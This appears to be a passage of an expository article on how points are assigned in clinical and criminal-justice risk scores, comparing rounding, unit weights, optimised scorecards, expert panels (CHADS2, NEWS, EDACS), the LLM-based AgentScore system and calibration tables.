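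The weakness of this method is that one coefficient, often with a very imprecise estimate, sets the value of every point. For age over 50, the 95% confidence interval ran from roughly 0 to 1.27. If the estimate had been 0.40 and the others had stayed the same, the card would have assigned 1, 2 and 3 points.

Some developers multiply by a further constant to reduce the rounding error. Péan de Ponfilly, Beresteanu and colleagues (2026), in *BACT-URIE*, studied people with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in their blood and predicted which of them had endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining or valves. They divided by the smallest coefficient, multiplied by 2 and rounded. That, at least, was the stated rule. For the card used on the first day, they divided by 1.17, the coefficient for bacteria in the urine, although two other coefficients were smaller:

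| Factor | Coefficient | Published points | Points if divided by 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device implanted in the heart | 1.62 | 3 | 5 |
| Infection acquired in hospital | 0.69 | 1 | 2 |
| Infection acquired in the community | 1.13 | 2 | 3 |
| Bacteria in the urine | 1.17 | 2 | 3 |
| Infected clots that have spread | 2.75 | 5 | 8 |

They may have excluded the place of infection from the search because it has three categories. The published card is as reasonable as the alternative, but its points depend on a choice unrelated to how well the card predicts. A second card, for the fourth day, uses a divisor of 0.96. On that card the heart device is worth 4 points instead of 3, mostly because the divisor changed, since the device's coefficient rose only from 1.62 to 1.70.

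With 34 cases of endocarditis among 233 patients, the sampling error is even larger. The confidence interval for infected clots covers any value from 3 to 7 points on the published scale.

### Unit weights

Unit weights keep only the direction of each factor:

$$\lambda_j = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \beta_j > 0 \\ -1 & \text{if } \beta_j < 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \beta_j = 0 \end{cases}$$

The Burgess method, used in the 1928 parole table and the TIMI score, gives each factor one point. It is easy to remember and keeps every factor that the regression kept. However, it gives every pair of factors the same score. In the example, a person with A and B has a risk of 24%, and a person with C and D has a risk of 55%. Both score 2 points, so no rule based on the total can treat them differently.

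The scale can also be wrong. In the logistic function, each point multiplies the odds by 2.7, whatever the factor's real strength, which for A is only 1.5. A person with several weak factors therefore gets a stated risk that is much too high, such as the 50% for A and B in the table. If all the factors were strong, the stated risk would be too low.

### The 2019 benchmark

Ustun and Rudin compared three of these methods (plain rounding, rescaled rounding and unit weights) with their own optimisation method. They used the six public datasets described earlier and allowed at most five items, with points from −5 to 5. For the three traditional methods, they first chose the best of 1,100 logistic regressions that met the limit on items, and then converted its coefficients. The rearrest data gave these results:

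| Method | Items left | CAL | AUC | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 1 | 7.3% | 0.555 | 0.643 |
| Rescaled rounding | 5 | 24.2% | 0.692 | 1.437 |
| Unit weights | 5 | 21.8% | 0.698 | 0.703 |
| Optimised | 5 | 2.4% | 0.699 | 0.609 |

CAL and AUC are averages from five-fold cross-validation, and the other two columns describe a final card that the researchers fitted to all the records.

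Plain rounding left only one item on the card, which explains why it ranked people so badly. Rescaled rounding and unit weights ranked people almost as well as the optimised card, but their predicted risks were off by more than 20 percentage points on average. Their logistic loss was also worse than the 0.677 obtained by assigning every prisoner the overall rate of 59%.

The 21.8% error for unit weights is an average over five cards, while the single card fitted to all the records had an error of 14.1%. The error evidently varies a good deal between sets of records, so the 21.8% figure calls for some caution.

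On the other five datasets, the results were as follows, with CAL first and AUC second:

| Event predicted | Plain | Rescaled | Unit | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client opens a bank account | 2.6%, 0.574 | 11.2%, 0.700 | 6.2%, 0.715 | 1.3%, 0.760 |
| High income | 10.5%, 0.787 | 19.5%, 0.813 | 25.4%, 0.814 | 2.6%, 0.854 |
| Breast mass is malignant | 10.5%, 0.832 | 16.2%, 0.846 | 8.5%, 0.842 | 5.0%, 0.843 |
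| Mushroom is poisonous | 22.1%, 0.890 | 8.0%, 0.951 | 19.9%, 0.969 | 1.8%, 0.989 |
| E-mail is spam | 15.0%, 0.620 | 29.5%, 0.875 | 33.4%, 0.861 | 11.7%, 0.928 |

Across all six datasets, the average AUC was 0.71 for plain rounding, 0.81 for rescaled rounding, 0.82 for unit weights and 0.85 for the optimised cards. The average calibration errors, in the same order, were 11%, 18%, 19% and 4%. Plain rounding therefore hurt ranking the most, while rescaled rounding and unit weights hurt calibration the most.

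In an extreme case from the bank data, the rescaled card had a logistic loss of 11.9, whereas predicting the overall rate of 11.3% for every client would have given a loss of about 0.35. The card's calibration error on the training data was also 11.3%. Both figures would make sense if the card assigned practically every client a chance of zero. When an event is rare, a card can be extremely overconfident and still have a calibration error that looks moderate.

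Other methods sometimes did better than the optimised score. On the breast data, rescaled rounding had a slightly higher AUC (0.846 against 0.843). The step-by-step method from the previous section matched or beat the optimised score on some measures. On the income data, it reached a slightly lower logistic loss (0.383 against 0.385) because the optimiser had not found the best card within its 20-minute limit.

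### How far to trust the comparison

Ustun and Rudin were testing their own method, and they acknowledge that their versions of the traditional methods leave out human input. In practice, experts choose items, try different multipliers and adjust points by hand. A developer would be unlikely to publish a rearrest score that plain rounding had reduced to one item.

The set-up probably made plain rounding look worse than it usually is. Many of the 1,100 regressions included a penalty that narrows 48 candidate factors to five by pulling coefficients towards zero. Smaller coefficients are more likely to round to zero. A developer who refitted the chosen factors without a penalty would often have kept more of them after rounding.

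The calibration figures also depend on the set-up, because the comparison put whole-number totals straight into the logistic function. Developers can avoid the resulting error of scale by reporting the observed frequency of the outcome at each total, as the TIMI developers did. The benchmark therefore measures calibration when nobody corrects the risks after rounding.

In the same experiments, when Ustun and Rudin applied plain rounding to all 1,100 regressions and kept the best card, the AUC rose from 0.555 to 0.676 for rearrest and from 0.620 to 0.910 for spam. Adjusting the points afterwards to reduce the logistic loss cut the calibration error from 5.2% to 1.4% for rearrest and from 26.5% to 16.3% for spam. Most of the damage therefore comes from rounding a single regression without checking the result, and whole numbers themselves do little harm.

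### The case for crude weights

The best-known defence of crude weights is *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979). Dawes called a model "proper" if its weights are the ones that predict best in the data, and "improper" if they come from anywhere else, including intuition or a decision to make them all equal. Dawes argued that improper models predict surprisingly well.

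In one of the examples, Dawes used the test scores, undergraduate grades and previous college's selectivity of 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon to predict how the faculty would later rate them. Predictions using regression weights estimated on half of the students had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings on new data. Predictions that weighted the standardised measures equally had a correlation of 0.48. The admissions committee's assessments had a correlation of 0.19, though that figure is based on only 23 students.

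Dawes also predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. Only two of the 30 happy couples argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did. Harford (2026) retells the example in *The surprising power of simple predictions* to explain why very simple models work.

Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at choosing the relevant factors and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome, but bad at combining them. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated its overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did. If a score's accuracy depends mostly on getting the factors and their directions right, the exact weights matter less.

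Regression weights also carry sampling error, which equal weights avoid. Dawes estimated that regression may need as many as 15 or 20 observations per factor before it predicts new data better than equal weights. For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of events matters more than the number of people, and some recent scores are based on few events. The endocarditis score was built from 34 cases, so one point per factor might well predict as accurately in new patients as the published weights. This argument does not apply to the score by Lee and colleagues, who had almost 12,000 events.

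There is also a mathematical reason why equal weights rank people well. Suppose that $d$ factors are equally common and independent of each other, and that all of them raise the risk. The correlation between the unit-weight total and the original regression total is then

$$r = \frac{\sum_j \beta_j}{\sqrt{d \sum_j \beta_j^2}}.$$

For the coefficients 0.4, 0.45, 0.9 and 1.3, $r$ is 0.90, even though the largest is more than three times the smallest. If each pair of factors has a correlation of 0.3, $r$ rises to 0.96, because people with one factor are then more likely to have the others. $r$ is much lower when one factor dominates. With independent factors and coefficients of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 2.4, it is only 0.67.

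The benchmark supports Dawes on this point more than its headline results suggest. On the breast and rearrest data, the two datasets closest to medicine and criminal justice, the AUC for unit weights was within 0.001 of the optimised score's AUC. The large losses were on the income, bank account and spam data.

The blood clot score is a recent medical example. Nikolić and colleagues did not use a rounding formula. They sorted the 12 factors into two tiers, worth 1 or 2 points, and used clinical judgement near the boundary. A high rating for poor general health before the operation (coefficient 0.591) got 2 points, and a raised marker of inflammation (0.584) got 1. The strongest factor, with a coefficient of 1.028, also got 2. Even so, ranking hardly suffered:

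| AUC | Regression | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,829 patients used for development | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| The same patients, corrected for overfitting | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 412 later patients | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The loss was 0.02 on the original data and 0.01 both after the correction and in the later patients. Some developers lose more by splitting a single measurement into two categories.

Nikolić and colleagues reported the calibration of the regression but did not estimate the calibration of the points. They published the observed rate of clots at each total and in three broad risk groups, but did not attach a predicted risk to each total. The study therefore cannot show how much the crude weights would have reduced the accuracy of the predicted risks. The regression may also be an unreliable standard for comparison, because its published formula gives a risk of 3.9% to a patient with none of the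 12 factors, yet only 3.0% of all the development patients with 0 to 4 points had a clot.

In criminal justice, too, developers use crude weights as a matter of policy as well as convenience. Ustun and Rudin quote Duwe and Kim, who wrote in 2016 that developers commonly replace "fine-tuned regression coefficients" with simple points to make a tool transparent and easy to use. Researchers have estimated that simple rules could let judges detain a third fewer defendants before trial while more defendants appeared in court. Nobody can observe what the detained defendants would have done if released, so the estimate relies on assumptions about them. But comparing simple rules with judges' own decisions is the right comparison for many courts and hospitals, where the alternative to a crude score is a person's unaided judgement.

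In one comparison on predicting reoffending, however, the Burgess method did worse than the best machine-learning models on ranking, accuracy and calibration.

The main limit of Dawes's case is that it measures success by correlation, which, like the AUC, stays the same if every prediction is multiplied by 10. Ranking the students was enough for Dawes, since an admissions committee can take applicants from the top of the list until the places run out. But a doctor deciding whether a 6% risk of stroke justifies a drug that can cause bleeding needs the number itself to be right, which correlation doesn't measure.

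### What later recalibration can repair

Developers who notice poor calibration can correct the stated risks without changing the points. A common method is Platt scaling, which fits a new logistic curve to the totals:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a s + b)}}$$

The data determine $a$, which stretches or compresses the scale, and $b$, which moves all the risks up or down. For the rescaled card, an $a$ of 0.26 and a $b$ of −2.08 undo the multiplication, and the predicted risk for a person with all four factors returns from 98% to 74%.

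Ustun and Rudin applied Platt scaling to their plain and rescaled cards. It improved calibration by centring the predictions and spreading them out, but did not raise the AUC where rounding had lowered it. The plain card for income still gave too few distinct risks, and on the rescaled card for rearrest, the observed risk still fell at some totals where the stated risk rose.

These faults remain because the new curve depends only on the total. Plain rounding gives people the same total whether they have neither A nor B, one of them, or both, provided their other factors match. When C and D are absent, these people's risks range from 12% to 24%, but any curve must assign them all the same risk. Unit weights likewise give 2 points both to people with a 24% risk and to people with a 55% risk, so any curve must assign those two groups the same risk. As long as $a$ is positive, the curve also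 keeps everyone in the same order, so it cannot correct the rescaled card's placement of A and B above C. Estimating a separate risk for each total could fix a dip in the observed risk, but it could not distinguish between people who share a total.

Errors in the scale and the intercept therefore harm calibration, and developers can correct them later if they have outcome data. These errors are most of what goes wrong with rescaled rounding and division by the smallest coefficient, and part of what goes wrong with unit weights. Ranking suffers when a score drops factors, ties people whose risks differ, or places a lower-risk person above a higher-risk one. These errors explain why plain rounding has a poor AUC and why unit weights rank people less well when one factor is much stronger than the rest. To correct them, developers have to go back to the individual factors and choose different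 points.

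## Points set or changed by expert panels

Developers can also choose points without any formula. A panel of experts may write the whole score and use data only to test it afterwards, as happened with CHADS2 and the UK's National Early Warning Score. Experts may also alter an already fitted score, as they did with the chest pain score EDACS. If a panel settles the points before anyone opens the test records, those records give a fair estimate of how well the score ranks people. An altered score needs its own test, because the performance figures from the fitting apply only to the original version.

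### CHADS2

Ustun and Rudin attribute the items and points of CHADS2 to a panel of experts, but the score was based on two older schemes, from the Atrial Fibrillation Investigators and the Stroke Prevention in Atrial Fibrillation trials. This earlier research had already linked the risk factors in CHADS2 to stroke. The experts' judgement shows mainly in the double weight given to a previous stroke.

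The Medicare records apparently had no influence on those points, so the AUC of 0.82 came from a real test of how well the score ranked patients. The stroke rates in the risk column were not tested, because Gage and colleagues calculated them from the same patients, and rates calculated from one group will fit that group whether or not they fit anyone else.

Later results were worse. In *Validation of the CHADS2 clinical prediction rule to predict ischaemic stroke*, Keogh, Wallace and colleagues (2011) pooled eight sets of patients, 2,815 people in all, and found an AUC of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.75). Part of the drop is probably because they sorted the totals into three bands before computing the AUC, so many patients with different totals counted as tied.

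Keogh and colleagues found no significant difference between predicted and observed strokes, but this is weak evidence of good calibration. There were few strokes, and all the patients were taking warfarin or aspirin, because withholding treatment would have been unethical. To estimate how many strokes untreated patients would have had, they raised the observed number by 68% for warfarin and 21% for aspirin, the percentages by which the drugs reduce risk. For warfarin that correction is much too small. If 100 patients would have had strokes without warfarin and the drug prevents 68, 32 strokes remain, and adding 68% to 32 gives only about 54.

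*Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) compared CHADS2 with models learned from data. The data were insurance claims from 12,586 Medicaid patients with atrial fibrillation, 14% of whom had a stroke within a year of diagnosis. The paper's own method produced a rule list, a series of if-then statements that a doctor reads from the top until one applies. The method could use 4,146 drugs and conditions as well as age and sex, but the finished lists had only seven lines. The table gives average AUCs on records not used for fitting.

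| Model | All patients | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list | 0.756 | 0.747 | 0.738 |
| CHADS2 | 0.721 | 0.717 | 0.730 |
| CHA2DS2-VASc | 0.677 | 0.671 | 0.701 |
| Decision tree (CART) | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.581 |
| Penalised logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.755 | 0.739 |
| Random forest | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.773 |

CHADS2 did respectably for a score fixed more than a decade earlier. It beat a decision tree trained on the same database as the test records, and among men it almost matched the rule list. The rule list was trained on patients like those in the test, so its overall lead of 0.035 reflects both a better choice of rules and a better fit to Medicaid patients. But nobody proved that the rule list was the best short model for these data, and a better one may exist. The comparison covers only how well the models rank patients by risk.

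CHA2DS2-VASc, which extends CHADS2 to eight items, ranked these patients less well than the original. Letham and colleagues also note that in its original calibration study, the estimated stroke risk was 9.6% at 7 points but 6.7% at 8. They take this as a sign that adding up the risk factors is a poor model. Chance is another possible explanation, since few patients score that high. In other groups of patients, the two scores have had similar AUCs, and CHA2DS2-VASc better identified people at truly low risk.

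### The National Early Warning Score

Hospital staff use the National Early Warning Score, or NEWS, to identify patients who may be deteriorating. They record breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and level of consciousness. Each measurement is scored from 0 to 3, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more points, for a maximum of 20.

British hospitals once used many different early warning scores, and in 2007 a task force of the Royal College of Physicians called for a single one. In 2010 Prytherch, Smith and colleagues offered a template in *ViEWS*, drawing on what was known about vital signs and outcomes, a literature review and their own earlier analysis of published scores. A working party then produced the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS)* (2012). So the consensus behind NEWS, like that behind CHADS2, rested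 on earlier work with data.

NEWS ranks patients well. In British hospital records, its AUC for death within 24 hours was 0.914 for surgical admissions and 0.902 for medical ones. An earlier test compared NEWS with 33 other early warning scores on 198,755 sets of vital signs from 35,585 admissions, and NEWS performed best. That test was not fully independent. Its records were probably the ones the ViEWS team had used, since both studies took British data from 2006 to 2008 with an average patient age of 68. Smith, who helped develop ViEWS, also sat on the college's development group for NEWS.

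In *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues (2020) reviewed 95 studies that developed or tested early warning scores, 40 of which tested NEWS. They judged every study to be at high risk of bias. Of the 84 studies that tested a score on outside data, 69 measured how well it ranked patients by risk, but fewer than one in five checked calibration, and none calculated net benefit.

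Gerry and colleagues write that a points total like that of NEWS has "no obvious correspondence to an absolute risk". A hospital can link 7 points to an urgent call without anyone stating how likely a patient with 7 points is to die. Nobody can then check the score's calibration, because there is no stated risk to compare with outcomes. Gerry and colleagues also question the common practice of giving every vital sign the same maximum of 3 points, because it assumes that they all predict deterioration equally well.

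Developers used statistical methods for 29 of the 34 new scores in the review and clinical consensus for only three. The statistical studies had many faults too, and a quarter of them had fewer than six patients with the event for each candidate variable. The review therefore does not support replacing panels with statistical methods as developers usually apply them.

Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, found 20 studies that compared care with and without NEWS or its 2017 revision, NEWS2. Combining 11 of them, they estimated that the odds of dying in hospital were 21% lower with the score (95% confidence interval 6% to 34%), but they rated the certainty of this finding as low. Seventeen of the 20 studies compared patients before and after the score was introduced, without a control group, so any other improvement in care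 over the same period would make the score look more effective. In seven studies, hospitals introduced NEWS together with other measures, such as a rapid response team.

Even firm evidence that NEWS improves outcomes would show only that hospitals do better when staff measure vital signs regularly and act on a total score. A version with different weights might do just as well, so the evidence would not justify the particular points NEWS uses.

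### EDACS and the demands of doctors

EDACS, the Emergency Department Assessment of Chest pain Score, helps emergency doctors decide which patients with chest pain can safely go home early. Than and colleagues published it in 2014. They fitted a logistic regression to 1,974 patients and multiplied the coefficients by eight, a number they chose because it gave a sensible score. They then asked clinicians for feedback and changed the score to make it more plausible and easier to use.

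The arbitrary multiplier did little harm. With a multiplier of eight, rounding shifts a coefficient by at most 0.0625, which changes the odds by about 6%. The multiplier also reduces the effect of manual changes. Moving an item by one point multiplies the odds by $e^{1/8}$, or 1.13, compared with 2.7 on a card made by plain rounding.

Ustun and Rudin cite EDACS as a score that had to meet requirements for "face validity" and "user friendliness". A score has face validity if it looks sensible to the people who will use it. For example, a doctor may distrust a score that gives no points for sweating, regardless of the regression results.

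Doctors may also make demands about the predictions themselves, for which Ustun and Rudin cite Reilly and Evans (2006). They might insist, for example, that no patient with a certain finding be classed as low risk. Points are a clumsy way to ensure this. EDACS counts totals below 16 as low risk, and a young woman whose pain gets worse when she breathes in or when someone presses on her chest can score as low as −8. The finding would need 24 points to lift her to 16, which would multiply the odds by 20 for everyone who has it. A separate rule that overrides the total meets the demand without distorting anyone's stated risk. The full EDACS protocol has such a rule, under which a patient qualifies as low risk only if the electrocardiogram and two blood tests are also normal.

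Than and colleagues tested the protocol on 608 other patients after the clinicians made their changes, which is the right order. It classified 51% of them as low risk, and none of those low-risk patients had a serious cardiac event. This result supports the final protocol as a whole, including its blood tests and electrocardiogram. To learn whether the clinicians' changes helped or hurt, the developers would have needed to run the unaltered score on the same patients.

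### Why a changed score needs a new test

Logistic regression chooses all its coefficients together. On the data used for fitting, and without any penalty, the result has a useful property for every yes-or-no factor $j$:

$$\sum_{i:\,x_{ij}=1} p_i \;=\; \sum_{i:\,x_{ij}=1} \mathbb{1}[y_i=+1]$$

The left side adds up the predicted risks of the people who have the factor, and the right side counts the events among them. The regression therefore predicts the correct number of events for people with diabetes, for people over 75, and so on. Changing one coefficient by hand makes the two sides unequal for that factor, and usually for the others too, because people often have several factors at once.

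In an invented example, each of 1,000 people may have factor A, factor B or both, and the two factors tend to occur together. The correct model has an intercept of −2 and one point for each factor. A panel decides that A matters more and raises its weight from 1 point to 2.

| Group | People | True risk | Risk after the change | Risk after refitting the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 400 | 11.9% | 11.9% | 8.5% |
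| A only | 100 | 26.9% | 50.0% | 40.6% |
| B only | 100 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 13.4% |
| Both | 400 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 53.4% |

The changed card predicts 417 events, although only about 301 will occur, and its calibration error rises from zero to 11.6 percentage points. If the developers keep 2 points for A and refit everything else, the intercept falls to −2.38, the best coefficient for B falls from 1 to 0.51, and the calibration error falls to 5.4 percentage points. So the panel's decision about A also made the old weight for B wrong, and refitting removed only about half of the calibration error.

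The AUC is 0.72 in all three versions. The change ranks people with only A above people with only B, but the two groups have the same risk, so the new order is no better or worse than a tie.

Performance figures calculated before a panel changes a score also no longer apply. If developers cross-validated a procedure that ended with rounding, and a panel then altered two items, the estimate describes the score before those changes. Recalculating the figures on the same records helps only if the panel had not seen the score's results on them. A panel that changes an item because the score did badly on the test records has used those records for fitting, so the new figures will probably overstate the score's performance.

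To test a panel's change, developers can run both the original and the altered score on records that nobody has looked at, either set aside beforehand or newly collected. The difference in logistic loss estimates how much the change worsened the predictions. Developers could in principle repeat the panel's work in every round of cross-validation instead, but the experts would remember their earlier decisions. Developers can also write the experts' requirements into the fitting as formal constraints, so that the other points adjust to them.

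Developers do not always explain or test such changes. Gerry and colleagues found two early warning scores whose developers had changed the weights of an existing score or added yes-or-no items to it without reporting why.

### What experts know that data may not show

Experts may know about risk factors that are too rare to estimate well from the data. Suppose that 5 of 2,000 patients have an unusual condition and 2 of them have the event, compared with 300 of the other 1,995. The condition's estimated logistic regression coefficient is 1.33, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.47 to 3.12, so the condition could lower the risk somewhat or multiply the odds by more than 20. A stepwise procedure would drop it, but a specialist might know from other research that it is dangerous.

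The problem is real, but a panel's answer may still be wrong, and data that can't be used to estimate the coefficient can't be used to check the panel's guess. Dawes's work suggests that experts are usually right about the direction of an effect, but it gives less reason to trust them on its size. A wrong guess about a factor this rare would hardly change the score's overall performance, though it could matter a great deal to those five patients.

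NEWS2 added a separate oxygen scale for a minority of patients, those with hypercapnic respiratory failure, whose lungs do not clear enough carbon dioxide. Their oxygen saturation is often low even when they are stable, and too much oxygen can harm them, so the ordinary scale could prompt the wrong treatment. The medical reasoning is sound, but the review by Scott and colleagues cannot show whether the change improved results, because only two of its studies examined NEWS2, and both compared it with care that used neither NEWS2 nor the original NEWS.

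Experts can also spot coefficients that reflect past treatment. Caruana and colleagues described the best-known case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). A model of death from pneumonia predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, who had died less often because hospitals treated them more intensively. A doctor who used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

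Suppose a condition carries a 30% risk of death without treatment, doctors treat everyone who has it, and treatment prevents two thirds of the deaths. The recorded death rate will be 10%. If other patients have a 15% risk, the condition's regression coefficient will be −0.46, and a scorecard might subtract a point for it. This coefficient is misleading, and more data would only make it more precise.

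This argument for involving experts has the clearest support, because the error has occurred in a real model and statistical checks on the same records would not reveal it. But experts can catch the error only when the result looks wrong. If treatment had reduced the risk from 30% to 20%, the coefficient would have been a plausible 0.35 instead of 0.89, and a panel would have had no reason to object. Selecting patients to avoid the error can protect against it better. Gage and colleagues excluded patients prescribed warfarin, so the drug could hardly distort their stroke rates, although doctors may have had reasons for not prescribing it to the others.

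A third possible benefit of panels is that clinicians accept the resulting scores, but the evidence for this is weaker than the scores' popularity suggests. The wide use of NEWS is weak evidence of acceptance, because NHS England requires ambulance services and acute hospitals to use NEWS2. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) asked 18 clinicians from six countries to compare pairs of scores. One score in each pair was a checklist with one point per item, and the other came from FasterRisk, a program that searches for good whole-number points. The researchers told the clinicians to assume that both predicted equally well.

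In 81% of 72 judgements, clinicians would rather have deployed the checklist, and in 85% they found it closer to how guidelines reason. Each clinician judged four pairs, so the 72 answers are not independent and the evidence is weaker than the reported p-values imply. The survey suggests that doctors care about the form of a score, but it included no score written by a panel and did not measure whether anyone used the scores with patients.

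### AgentScore

The checklists in that survey came from AgentScore, a system that gives part of the panel's job to large language models. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues released it in January 2026. It builds a checklist in five steps:

1. A language model (GPT-5 in the main experiments) reads a description of the data and proposes yes-or-no rules. These may use a threshold, a ratio, a change over time or a short combination of conditions. The model sees summary statistics but no individual patient's records.
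2. Ordinary software tests each rule on the data. It discards rules that rank patients too poorly on their own and rules that flag mostly the same patients as a rule it has already kept.
3. A second language-model agent rejects rules that make no medical sense. It cannot add or change any.
4. A third agent assembles a short checklist from the remaining rules, with one point for each, and revises it as the software reports how well each version performs.
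5. The software picks the total at which a patient counts as high risk.

One of the resulting checklists predicts death within three years for people with cystic fibrosis. Three of its four rules use FEV1, the amount of air a person can blow out in one second, as a percentage of the normal value. A patient gets one point for a fall of at least 15% from their best result in five years, one for a value of 50% or less, and another for 30% or less. The fourth rule gives a point for long courses of intravenous antibiotics. Two points mean high risk. Anyone at 30% or less also meets the 50% rule, so very poor lung function alone earns two points and a high-risk label. This overlap in effect creates unequal weights, which the checklist format was meant to avoid.

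The researchers compared AgentScore with other methods on eight tasks from American hospital records, such as predicting death among patients with heart failure. In the table, RiskSLIM is Ustun and Rudin's optimisation method, and Optimal Checklists is a method that selects one-point rules from a fixed list.

| Method | Average AUC | Tasks with the highest AUC of these four |
|---|---|---|
| AgentScore | 0.71 | 3 |
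| FasterRisk | 0.68 | 1 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.66 | 1 |
| Optimal Checklists | 0.62 | 3 |

AgentScore had the best average but scored below at least one of the other methods on five of the eight tasks. The comparison also put the optimised scores at a disadvantage, because the researchers limited RiskSLIM and FasterRisk to weights of −1, 0 and 1 to match the checklist format, whereas Ustun and Rudin's benchmark allowed −5 to 5. AgentScore could also use newly constructed ratios and trends, while the other methods were limited to simple thresholds. Its lead may therefore be due more to better features than to a better search. Ordinary logistic regression, with no limit on its weights, averaged 0.72.

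AgentScore also ranked patients better than existing guidelines in two tests on outside data. For deaths in intensive care, the researchers built a checklist at one hospital and tested it at another against SOFA and SAPS-I, two established scores. For cystic fibrosis, they built it on British patients and tested it on Canadian ones, against criteria for referring patients for a lung transplant. They left the existing tools unchanged except for their thresholds. The results are encouraging, but the comparison favored AgentScore because it was trained on the outcome being tested. SOFA's developers designed it to describe organ failure, and the transplant criteria are meant for deciding on referral.

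When a language model wrote the checklist alone, without testing its rules against data, the average AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.59. Removing only the repeated revisions lowered it from 0.71 to 0.69. These figures show how far plausible-looking rules can fall short when nobody checks them against outcomes, although they apply to a language model and not to a panel of doctors.

The main results measure how well AgentScore ranks patients, and its stated risks would need separate work. For the statistical analysis, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues computed a patient's probability as the share of rules the patient satisfied, so someone who meets two of four rules gets 50%, whatever the event. Only 5.4% of patients in the atrial fibrillation task died in hospital, so such probabilities could be far too high.

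AgentScore offers no performance guarantee. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues state that it may not find the best possible checklist and can miss predictive patterns that the language model does not propose. They describe the checklists as research products not for clinical use. An exact solver could prove which checklist is best among those built from the rules that survive the screening, but the proof would not cover rules that the language model never proposed.

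## From a point total to a stated risk and a risk category

However developers assign the points, they must still decide what risk each total represents. Some convert the total to a risk with the logistic function. The developers of TIMI and of Pennsylvania's sentencing score instead counted how often the event happened at each total.

For a crude score, the choice matters a lot. Every TIMI item is worth one point, and in the logistic function five more points multiply the odds by $e^5$, or about 148. Among the patients in the TIMI study, the odds of an event rose only about 14-fold from the lowest band (0 or 1 point, 4.7%) to the highest (6 or 7 points, 40.9%).

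### Why a table always fits its own sample

A developer who copies the observed risk $\bar{p}_s$ at each total into the table as the stated risk $r_s$ makes every gap in the calibration error zero:

$$\text{CAL} = \sum_s \frac{n_s}{n}\,\lvert \bar{p}_s - \bar{p}_s \rvert = 0$$

This argument holds however the points are assigned. A card that gave one point to defendants born on an odd-numbered day would be perfectly calibrated on its own sample. Its table would correctly give both groups a risk close to the overall rate, but it would not help a judge tell higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

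When a table of risks is applied to new people from the same population, its only calibration error is sampling error. Ustun and Rudin's benchmark instead put totals straight into the logistic function, and the unit-weight score for rearrest had a calibration error of 21.8%. If a developer had made a table from the same roughly 18,000 training records, with six equally common totals, chance would have left an average gap of about 1.6 percentage points between stated and observed risk on the 4,500 test records. That is smaller than the optimised score's 2.4%. The benchmark is therefore poor evidence about the calibration of scores that come with a table.

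### What a table cannot repair

A table that converts point totals to risks does not change how a score ranks patients. *A New Risk Scheme to Predict Ischemic Stroke and Other Thromboembolism* compares several scores, including CHADS2 and CHA2DS2-VASc, on the ATRIA cohort, a large group of Californian patients with atrial fibrillation, during time without anticoagulants. CHA2DS2-VASc gives one more point than CHADS2 for age 75 or over (2 instead of 1) and adds a point each for age 65 to 74, vascular disease and female sex. Rates are strokes and other clots per 100 person-years.

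| Points | CHADS2: events | CHADS2: rate | CHA2DS2-VASc: events | CHA2DS2-VASc: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 121 | 1.20 | 21 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 253 | 2.59 | 46 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 178 | 3.72 | 121 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 81 | 6.19 | 193 | 2.80 |
| 5 | 19 | 4.23 | 175 | 4.31 |
| 6 | 11 | 10.84 | 85 | 4.77 |
| 7 | | | 24 | 4.82 |
| 8 | | | 14 | 7.82 |
| 9 | | | 5 | 16.62 |

Both columns of rates come from the same patients, so both are perfectly calibrated on them. But the rate of 0.36 per 100 person-years at 0 CHADS2 points is an average of two different groups, which no change to the CHADS2 table can separate. Everyone with 0 points on CHA2DS2-VASc also has 0 on CHADS2, and these people had 1 event in 2,493 person-years, or 0.04 per 100. The others with 0 on CHADS2 had 21 events in 3,633 person-years, or 0.58 per 100.

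Over the whole range, the c-index was 0.69 for CHADS2, 0.70 for CHA2DS2-VASc and 0.73 for the cohort's own ATRIA score. Gouda et al. (2026) found in *Predictors of ischemic stroke and major bleeding among patients with atrial fibrillation* that adding routinely available clinical factors to CHA2DS2-VASc substantially improved ranking.

A table can also give a lower risk to people with more points. In the ATRIA cohort, the CHADS2 rate fell from 6.19 at 4 points to 4.23 at 5. With 19 events at 5 points, the fall could easily be chance (p is about .13). Anyone developing a new score who found such a fall would have to publish a risk that looks absurd, merge the two totals (which gives both a rate of 5.7), or fit a curve that cannot fall as points rise.

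The number of totals also limits the number of stated risks. Three yes-or-no items distinguish eight kinds of patient, but if each item is worth one point, there are only four totals. With more totals, fewer people share each one, which makes its risk harder to estimate. The ATRIA score runs from 0 to 15, and patients with 15 points had no events in 7 person-years. The table therefore lists their rate as zero, though the true rate could be as high as 53 per 100 person-years.

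### Noisy cells

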